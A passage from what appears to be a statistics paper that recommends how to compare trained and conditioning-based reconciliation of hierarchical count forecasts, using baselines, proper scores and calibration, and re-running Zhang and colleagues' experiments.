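Both methods should start from the same base forecasts, on hierarchies small enough for an assignment matrix. The comparison should vary the length of the training record and the strength of the dependence, because training needs a long record and has most to gain when dependence is strong and stable. It should also include bottom-up, the empirical distribution and a joint model of the bottom series, used both alone and as the input to conditioning. Otherwise, training might win only because independence was a bad assumption. Hu and Kang add that researchers should state what they are evaluating, such as a proper score, calibration or the cost of a decision, separately from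 how they construct the forecasts. For counts, that could mean the joint log or Brier score, the ranked probability score at each level, and calibration histograms for the bottom series and the total. Reporting $c$ as well would let readers subtract the automatic gain.

Much of this would take little work. Zhang and colleagues have published their data and code, and their method already computes the base probability of every point in the complete domain. Adding conditioning to their four experiments would only require dividing the probabilities of the coherent points by their sum. For the weekly simulation and the M5 sales, the full table would have to be computed first, because the stepwise method never builds it, but with 1,024 and 10,625 points it is small enough to compute directly.
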